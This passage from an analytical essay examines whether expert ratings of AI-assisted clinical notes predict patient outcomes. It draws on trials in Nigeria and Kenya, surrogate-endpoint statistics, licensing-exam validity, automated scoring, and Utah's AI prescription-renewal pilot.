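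Experts can often recognize a better answer than they would have written. In the OMNI study, four medical practitioners rated replies to Reddit questions on ten qualities. Some replies came from chatbots and others from users whom the forum had tagged as physicians. More than 90% of the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were positive on nine of the ten qualities, while at least 45% of the ratings of the physicians' replies were negative on nine of the ten. The tagged users were replying voluntarily on a public forum, and the researchers had not verified their credentials, so the result isn't a fair test of how physicians treat their own patients.

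The study also asked the clinicians to imagine an expert's answer before rating anything. Only three of the 15 felt very confident that they could, and eight felt "somewhat confident". If a clinician imagines a worse answer than the tool's, they may mark the tool down for including something they hadn't thought of.

An expert who can't improve on an answer can still check parts of it. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the adjudicators confirmed many errors that another reader or GPT-5 had pointed out. However, they saw only suspicious passages, and some of the comments may have swayed them. Checking an answer against evidence also makes a disagreement easier to settle, because a colleague can look up the same source.

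Suppose a tool recommends an unfamiliar combination of cancer drugs. A pharmacist can check the doses and interactions, and an oncologist can check whether the trial the tool cites enrolled similar patients. The oncologist may also know that the patient can't travel to the hospital every week. But if the combination passes these checks, neither expert can tell from the recommendation whether the patient will live longer than on the treatment that expert would have chosen.

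## When expert ratings and patient results diverge

Studies in Nigeria and Kenya have compared expert ratings of AI advice with more direct evidence from patients. In both countries, physicians who read the written records judged that the AI had improved care. But in Nigeria, physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement, and in Kenya, a large trial found no clear benefit to patients.

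### One set of plans, two groups of physicians

In the Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, 21 community health workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano wrote care plans before and after feedback from a model. The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. After the feedback, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported that the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

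A physician examined each patient afresh and treated them under a separate plan, so neither of the health worker's two plans was used. The physician later rated those two plans, labeled A and B, with the laboratory results available. The order was supposed to be random, but an error in the records system always put the unassisted plan first, and physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly. The researchers had fixed the error by February 25 and left out the earlier ratings, which reduced the sample for this comparison to 491 visits, 450 of them with usable ratings.

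The blinding was imperfect too. When physicians guessed which plan was AI-assisted, they were right 58% of the time. They also gave better ratings to plans they believed were assisted, which would have favored the AI.

Even so, the physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The share of plans that omitted a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. For about half the patients, the physicians expected the same harm from both plans.

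Three academic physicians in Kano, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them reviewed each patient's plans, and they did not know which plan was the unassisted one either. The researchers had chosen patients whose unassisted plan the on-site physician considered especially harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how the AI feedback changed each group's ratings of these 59 patients' plans.

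| Judgment | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| It would cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| It would raise the risk of lasting harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| It is the less harmful of the two plans | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All the academic physicians' figures are statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' are. But the on-site figures are imprecise because they cover only 59 patients, and the two groups' figures for lasting harm were close. The groups differed most clearly on which plan was less harmful. They also disagreed about individual plans. On short-term harm, agreement between the on-site physician and each of the two academic reviewers was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.06 and 0.03).

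When the researchers read the cases, the difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI feedback had changed these patients' plans, and the academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra care than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore knee would take tablets for years. The researchers had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, and that return visits were rare. Nobody followed the patients long enough to find out which group was right.

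To check the plans without relying on physicians' opinions, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. With AI feedback, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative (for 48% of patients, down from 52%), but more negative tests for the other two conditions. The feedback added 27 anemia tests, one of which found anemia. Of the 49 adults with an abnormal result for anemia, the unassisted plans would have tested 4 and the assisted plans 5. Wrong or missing treatment for the three conditions fell by 0.4 percentage points from 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

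The on-site physicians would also have tested only 4 of those 49 adults. Examining patients gave them information that a reader lacks, but their judgment was still not a perfect standard.

### What a reader of notes can't see

A note contains only what the health worker noticed and wrote down. Suppose a patient complains of tiredness and the health worker doesn't ask about bleeding. The note then describes a tired patient with no other symptoms, and a plan of rest and vitamins seems to fit. A reader would have to suspect that a question was missing, whereas a physician with the patient can ask it.

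The academic physicians in Kano had more information than most readers because they also saw the on-site physician's notes and the test results. But even a good physician's note leaves out much of what happens during a visit, such as whether the patient seemed likely to follow the advice.

The model that gave the feedback also worked from the health worker's note. Its feedback could make the plan match the recorded symptoms more closely, which a reader would notice and approve of, without making the plan more suitable for the patient.

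To see how much the missing information mattered, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated the feedback again. The model's advice about tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but on average more than one recommendation per patient would still have moved the plan further from the physician's. Incomplete notes therefore seem to explain only part of the problem. The health workers also did little to filter out poor recommendations. Of all the changes the model recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers adopted.

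### Written cases and real patients in Kenya

*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 short written cases. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the models higher on 9 of 11 qualities. On following guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. But the written cases supplied the facts, so the comparison doesn't test whether the clinicians or models would have discovered them in a real patient.

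Another study took place in early 2025 at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda uses a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about AI Consult, rated the records of 5,666 visits. According to their ratings, after an initial adjustment period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors.

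History-taking showed the largest gain, but it is also where better writing is easiest to mistake for better care. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer, someone reading the notes can't tell whether they asked. By the end of the study, notes written with AI Consult had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. Some of the improvement may come from clinicians writing down more of what they already did.

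About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness.

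The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, but the adjusted odds ratio favors AI, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjustment is reasonable, but with fewer than 200 failures spread over 103 clinicians, the estimate depends heavily on it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second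 pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which makes it sound as if the AI group had fewer.

The trial neither shows a benefit nor rules out a modest one. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. That is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of five fewer. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and an effect that large now looks unlikely. But five fewer failures per 1,000 would still be worth having, because it would prevent about 2,000 failures across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year.

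### Whether the ratings and the results conflict

AI Consult may have improved physicians' ratings of care even though its effect on patients was unclear. The 2025 figures imply that physicians saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, and that it prevented about seven of these errors per 100 visits. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most of what the physicians called errors had no visible consequence within two weeks. If one in 20 of the prevented errors would have led to a failure, the tool would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's interval.

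A less favorable explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research center involved in the trial, treats the ratings as evidence of better decisions. But the trial also counted some decisions directly, and these changed little. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79% without. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with the tool and 24% without. These groups were small and neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't rule out better decisions elsewhere. The software also let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes, so the family physicians may sometimes have been rating the model's text.

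The trial's main outcome, treatment failure, also depended partly on expert opinion. It included death, unplanned emergency care, coming back with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis and an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of the panel that had rated the notes then decided whether each reported event counted, using a summary that did not reveal the patient's group. Deaths and hospital admissions leave less room for opinion, but there were only 14 with AI Consult and 17 without it.

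A two-week follow-up can also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An alert from AI Consult prompted Njeri to check the boy's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent the boy home. If he had then stayed well for two weeks, the trial might have recorded no failure despite the missed defect.

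### What a surrogate endpoint has to do

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of the result that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true result.

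*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, states Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the true result.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true result are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true result.

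For expert ratings of notes, the fourth condition would be

P(failure | rating, tool) = P(failure | rating)

For ratings of patients' notes to serve as a surrogate for treatment failure, patients whose notes received the same rating must have the same chance of failure with and without the tool. The ratings then capture the tool's full effect on treatment failure.

Correlation is only the third of Prentice's criteria. Careful clinicians probably write better notes and also treat patients better, so good notes may well correlate with good results. But a tool that improves the notes without making the clinician more careful won't necessarily improve the results. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that even meeting Prentice's criteria does not prove causation, because the surrogate and the true result may share a common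 cause.

A treatment can even improve the surrogate and harm the patient, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced these irregularities, and patients who had them were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug increased deaths from heart problems.

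The same thing could happen with notes. Suppose a tool drafts notes so complete that clinicians examine their patients less thoroughly.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that experts rate as good | 50% | 80% |
| Treatment failures among patients with good notes | 2% | 4% |
| Treatment failures among patients with poor notes | 6% | 7% |
| Treatment failures overall | 4.0% | 4.6% |

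In both columns, patients with good notes do better, so the ratings correlate with the results. An evaluator who knew only the failure rates without the tool would expect the overall failure rate to fall to 2.8%. Instead it rises to 4.6%, because patients with good notes have a 2% failure rate without the tool and 4% with it, which violates the fourth condition. Nothing in the Kenyan trial suggests that AI Consult does this kind of harm, but the expert ratings of the notes could not have ruled it out.

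The Kenyan trial can't validate expert ratings as a surrogate. The first condition requires an effect on treatment failure, which the trial did not establish. AI Consult does meet the second condition, because it clearly improved the ratings. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed visits, which would let other researchers check whether the two are correlated. But at a failure rate of about 2%, those visits would include only about 40 failures.

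*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that they require a trial large enough to show an effect on the true result, and surrogates are supposed to make such trials unnecessary. Researchers can instead pool many trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true result. There are still far too few trials of AI advice in primary care to do this. Even a successful validation would apply only to tools that work in a similar way. Ratings that predicted results for a tool that suggests tests might not predict them for one that writes notes.

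### Judges trained to imitate the raters

Training a model judge on expert ratings teaches it to predict those ratings, but adds no information about what happened to the patients. Suppose expert ratings correlate with patients' results at 0.3, and a judge correlates with the ratings at 0.9. If the judge's departures from the experts have nothing to do with the results, its own correlation with them is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Otherwise, it can be anywhere in the range

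0.9 × 0.3 ± √[(1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.3²)]

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. A judge could therefore match the experts very closely and still tend to prefer the plans that work out worse for patients.

Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the Kenyan records with the same instructions as the physicians. Kappa for whether a record contained a history-taking error was 0.26 between two physicians, 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, and 0.31 between o3 and a physician. Both models would count as good judges by the usual standard, but their ratings mostly showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did.

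| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the divergence, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model before another graded the notes. Penda also tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, told them how they compared with their colleagues, and coached them to do better. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. Learning to resolve one model's alerts may have raised the clinicians' scores from similar models more than it improved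 their care.

The models could also be closer to the truth than the physicians, because random mistakes by raters make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a tool reduces the share of visits with an error from 40% to 30%, a 25% reduction. Raters who misjudge a random 30% of visits would report errors in 46% of visits without the tool and 42% with it, a 9% reduction. The physicians' low agreement suggests that they made many such mistakes. More ratings of the same records can't show which explanation is right.

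Model judges don't always favor AI-assisted work. In the Nigerian study, GPT-5 also rated the plans for harm, and its ratings, like the on-site physicians', showed no significant improvement with AI feedback. But GPT-5 predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the physicians, and lasting harm from 57%, compared with 9%. GPT-5 would therefore give a clinic a very different estimate of how dangerous its health workers' plans were than its own physicians would.

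### When expert review is enough

Evaluators can't simply replace expert ratings with patients' results. The Nigerian study's team (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) points out in a presentation, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, that effects on health are almost always small and that a patient's true condition is usually unknown. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. Such trials are also slow. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were already available.

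Patients' own reports and choices can be misleading too. Korom and colleagues found that patients sought care elsewhere after their visit less often when a physician rater judged that they had received inappropriate medication (7.9%) than when they had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with the antibiotics they wanted. A tool optimized to keep patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to overprescribe.

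Expert review is often enough to reject or correct a tool. If a tool recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, a pharmacist can recognize the error from earlier research on that drug, without waiting for patients to be harmed. Expert review is also enough for questions about the document itself, such as whether a summary matches the patient's records. It can also help a developer decide which version of a tool is worth testing in a trial, as long as the experts look beyond how well the tool's notes read.

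Expert ratings can also justify continued use of a cheap tool. AI Consult costs about four cents per patient, and the panel in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. A clinic that wants more complete records could reasonably use it on that evidence while watching for harm.

Expert ratings of notes are not enough to show that a tool makes patients healthier, or to justify a health ministry funding it instead of more nurses or medicines. The World Bank's edition of the Nigerian study, also titled *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, concludes that this kind of LLM support for health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. Expert ratings are weakest as evidence when the tool helped write the notes or would replace the person who examines the patient.

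A clinic that can't run a trial with 139,000 patients can copy the Nigerian design. Physicians examine the patients before rating the plans, and laboratory tests check for some common conditions. This design needs only hundreds of patients because it compares two plans for the same person. It can reveal when a plan that reads well doesn't suit the patient, though not whether patients recover faster.

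## How licensing establishes and withdraws validity

Boards that license physicians and lawyers face the same problem as a hospital testing an AI tool. They can't let every candidate practice for five years and count the patients or clients who come to harm, so they use an examination as a proxy. They have had decades to work out how to show that the proxy is good enough for a particular decision, and what to do when it no longer is.

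### From the job to the pass mark

An examination board starts by finding out what newly licensed people do at work. It surveys practitioners about how often they perform each task and how much harm a mistake could do. It then turns the answers into a content plan that sets the share of questions on each subject, and practitioners write questions to fit the plan. The board tests new questions by including them, unscored, in a live examination. If strong candidates get a question wrong more often than weak ones do, it probably has a flaw, such as a second defensible answer, and the board rewrites or drops it.

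Experts also set the pass mark. In a widely used method named after the psychologist William Angoff, each expert imagines a candidate who is barely competent enough for a license and estimates the chance that the candidate would answer each question correctly. Suppose three physicians do this for four questions.

| | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
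| Question 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Question 3 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Question 4 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Pass mark | 72.5% | 60% | 70% | 67.5% |

On a 200-question examination of the same difficulty, the panel's pass mark would be 135 correct answers. In practice, the experts usually discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on each question, and revise. The result is still an opinion, and with as much spread as in this example, another panel of three could easily set the mark four percentage points, or eight questions, higher or lower. Boards use larger panels partly for this reason.

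Real pass marks vary too. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) raised the mark for its Step 2 Clinical Knowledge test from 214 to 218 in July 2025. A score of 265 on the Uniform Bar Examination has been enough for a law license in Minnesota but not in Texas. A pass therefore means that a candidate met a standard some group of experts chose. Most evaluations of AI tools offer less than that, since few set a pass mark.

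### Validity belongs to a use

Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three US associations for education research, psychology and measurement, a test can be validated only for a particular use of its scores, as with the Mayo Clinic's judge discussed earlier. The *Standards* also require the pass mark of a licensing test to reflect what the job demands, and forbid a board to adjust it to control how many people pass.

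Michael Kane turned this principle into a procedure, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Anyone who wants to use a test score first writes down every inference between the candidate's answers and the decision, then looks for evidence on each. The argument for a medical license goes roughly like this.

| Inference | What has to be true | Typical evidence |
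|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the answers | Checks of the answer key and of agreement between graders |
| Generalization | The candidate would do about as well on other questions from the same plan | Reliability |
| Extrapolation | People who score higher treat patients better | Studies of later practice |
| Decision | Licensing people above the mark and refusing the rest protects patients | The pass-mark study, and what happens to both groups |

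Nearly all agreement studies of model judges concern the scoring inference. Even perfect agreement would leave the other three inferences untested.

The USMLE's Step 1, a test of basic medical science, shows why a score's validity depends on its use. Hospitals used to rank applicants for specialist training by their Step 1 scores. McGaghie, Cohen and Wayne (2011), in *Are USMLE Step 1 and 2 Scores Valid Measures for Postgraduate Medical Residency Selection Decisions?*, compared USMLE scores with trainees' measured clinical skills, such as inserting a catheter, and found correlations between −0.05 and 0.29. In January 2022, the USMLE program replaced numerical scores for Step 1 with a pass or fail result. Licensing boards still rely on the examination, but hospitals can no longer use it to rank applicants.

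The extrapolation inference is the hardest to support because people who fail don't go on to practice, so researchers can only compare doctors who passed well with those who barely passed. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, using about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Each additional point on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death, and a 20-point difference with a risk about 4% lower. No study of this kind can fully rule out that higher-scoring doctors found jobs in better hospitals. Still, this evidence links exam scores to patients' deaths, and no comparable evidence exists for any model judge.

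### How a machine becomes a grader

Testing organizations were using programs to grade essays long before chatbots existed, and they wrote down the conditions for doing so. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) gives the thresholds for e-rater, the essay-scoring program used by ETS, which runs the GRE for applicants to graduate school.

| Check | Threshold |
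|---|---|
| Agreement between the program and trained human raters (weighted kappa or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall compared with agreement between two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the program's average score and the humans' | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any subgroup of candidates | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

At a correlation of 0.70, the program's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores, and at any lower correlation they leave most of it unexplained. The separate limit on how far the program can fall short of the agreement between two people stops it from qualifying at 0.72 when two people would reach 0.90.

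Many model judges are checked only against the level of agreement between humans. MedHELM's jury, at 0.47 against 0.43 between clinicians, would pass that check but fail the 0.70 minimum. The coefficients differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. By ETS's reasoning, agreement of 0.43 between two humans calls for fixing the rubric or the rater training before automating the scoring.

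The limit for subgroups is justifiably stricter than the overall one. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China noticeably higher than human raters did, a difference that an average over all candidates largely hides. The same check would suit model judges, whose errors also vary by language and by tool.

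Good agreement on ordinary essays also doesn't protect a program from people who set out to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to try to trick the program, and one got the top score by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times. For the GRE, ETS has therefore used e-rater alongside a human rater, and when their scores differ by too much, the essay goes to a second person. This requires at least one human reading per essay, indefinitely, which is an expense most users of model judges hope to avoid.

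In Step 3 of the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, candidates manage simulated patients on a computer by ordering tests and treatments, and a program has scored those orders since 1999. Experts rated a sample of performances, and statisticians fitted the scoring formula to their ratings. The program scores a record of actions, so it doesn't have to interpret prose. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the USMLE with the Federation of State Medical Boards, researched automated scoring of written notes but did not put it into use. Physicians graded the notes that candidates wrote in the Step 2 Clinical Skills examination. After that examination ended, the NBME released about 44,000 of the notes to help researchers develop automated scoring.

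Bar examiners have been more cautious. Lawyers in each state grade the essays, after practicing on sample answers until they apply the same standard. The National Conference of Bar Examiners also planned to use human graders for the written answers on its successor to the Uniform Bar Examination, due in the first states in July 2026.

### When a model passes

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile depended on the comparison group.

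| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the February examination in Illinois | About 90th | |
| People taking a July examination | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Many people who sit the February examination have already failed in July, so they are easy to outscore. Martínez also questioned GPT-4's essay scores, because official bar graders hadn't marked the essays. But licensing depends on a fixed mark rather than a percentile, and GPT-4's reported score was still well above every state's pass mark. Later models are much stronger.

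Someone who can choose the right drug in a written case has almost always spent years around patients, and can usually also notice that a patient is short of breath or has misunderstood a question. The examination doesn't test these abilities directly and doesn't need to, because in people they tend to come with the knowledge it does test, and because a medical license also requires a degree and supervised training. Norcini and colleagues found their link between scores and deaths in physicians. Nobody has shown that it holds for models, which can have the knowledge without the abilities and training that usually accompany it in people.

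Even the generalization inference is weaker for a model. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 examination-style questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust of the six models and by about 38 for the least robust. Physicians might also find the altered questions harder, but a drop of 38 points suggests that the model had been relying on familiar answer patterns.

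In a larger test of extrapolation, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, three models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use. Users left out important details, and the models' replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Current models may be better at asking for missing details, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that.

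A failed examination is still informative, because a model that can't name the right treatment when it has all the facts shouldn't be expected to do so in a clinic.

### How boards withdraw scores and examinations

In January 2024, the USMLE program announced that it was invalidating the scores of a group of candidates associated with Nepal, because their results suggested they had seen questions beforehand. The group numbered 832, according to court documents. The program relied on statistical evidence, such as improbably similar answers between candidates, and offered those affected a chance to prove themselves on a new examination. One of them, the physician Latika Giri, sued the NBME for discrimination by national origin. A federal judge in Washington refused to restore the scores while the case went on.

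In Kane's terms, the generalization inference had failed. A score on memorized questions doesn't show how someone would do on others, even if every answer was correct and counted accurately. The same is true of a model's score when its training data included the test questions. The USMLE program could act because it had every candidate's answers and a supply of secret questions for a retest, but buyers of AI tools rarely have either.

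The Step 2 Clinical Skills examination ended for different reasons. Since 2004, candidates had traveled to one of a few test centers to examine actors playing patients, and had paid about $1,300 plus travel costs. Nearly all US graduates passed. The program suspended the examination in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in January 2021 dropped its plans to bring the examination back. It left all earlier results in force.

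There was evidence that such examinations measure something important. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 physicians who had taken Canada's version. Those who scored two standard deviations lower on communication later had 38% more upheld complaints. So a valid examination can still be dropped if it costs too much for the few people it screens out. Medical schools now have to judge these skills themselves, and boards have no common national test to check the schools' judgments against.

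To save money, the State Bar of California replaced the national multiple-choice test with its own for the February 2025 bar examination and let candidates take it remotely. Many of them suffered crashes and lost answers. In April, the State Bar disclosed the sources of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The test-preparation company Kaplan had written 100, and 48 came from an examination for first-year law students. ACS Ventures, the State Bar's testing consultant, had drafted the other 23 with the help of AI. The California Supreme Court, which oversees admission to the bar, didn't know about the use of AI until the State Bar announced it.

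The State Bar replied that experts had reviewed the questions and that the questions together exceeded its reliability target of 0.80. That figure covers all 171 questions, so the 23 AI-assisted ones could have been poor without pulling it below the target. It also doesn't measure whether the questions tested what a new lawyer needs. ACS's assurances were less convincing because it had both drafted questions and advised on their quality. None of this proves that the AI-assisted questions were bad, but the board had skipped or rushed the usual steps, so when people asked, it had little evidence that they were good.

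In May, the court approved estimated scores for some of the lost answers and a raw pass mark of 534, below the 560 that a standard-setting study had supported. The initial pass rate was 55.9%, compared with 33.9% a year earlier. The court made the pass decisions as fair as it could, but nobody can now say how many of the extra candidates would have passed a sound examination. The court also ordered a return to the national multiple-choice test for July.

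### Utah's permission for an AI tool

Utah has let an AI tool perform a task that the law reserves for licensed people. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

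The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Some commentators describe the agreement as a license, but it isn't one, and its text expressly rules out any endorsement of the technology.

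Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, but someone renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine while their kidneys are failing. The study therefore provides little evidence about renewals, and the pilot has to supply it.

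The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic describes the limits of 250 and 1,000 as applying to each group of medicines, which would mean far more review than the agreement's wording requires. The agreement also names how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. A sample of 250 patients is too small to reveal rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

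Doctronic's plan also includes a model judge, which reviews every patient interaction for quality and safety. The plan does not describe any test of that judge against physicians.

### What the physicians agreed with

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* summarizes the data the state released. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

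| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information or agrees with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Overall agreement is therefore about 85%, and kappa about 0.61. The right-hand column is more worrying. The AI would have renewed between six and seven of the roughly 26 requests that a physician didn't think ready for renewal, or a quarter. Not all of these renewals would have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports that the disagreements so far were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But in phase 3, most such renewals would go out without a physician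 seeing them.

A higher figure of 97% is also cited. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) explains it as the agreement rate after a secondary review. If that review covered only the disagreements, it could raise the rate but not lower it.

Like the physicians who rated clinical notes in Kenya, the reviewers in Utah could judge only from recorded information, which the AI had gathered. The Utah reviewers also work for the company whose tool they are checking.

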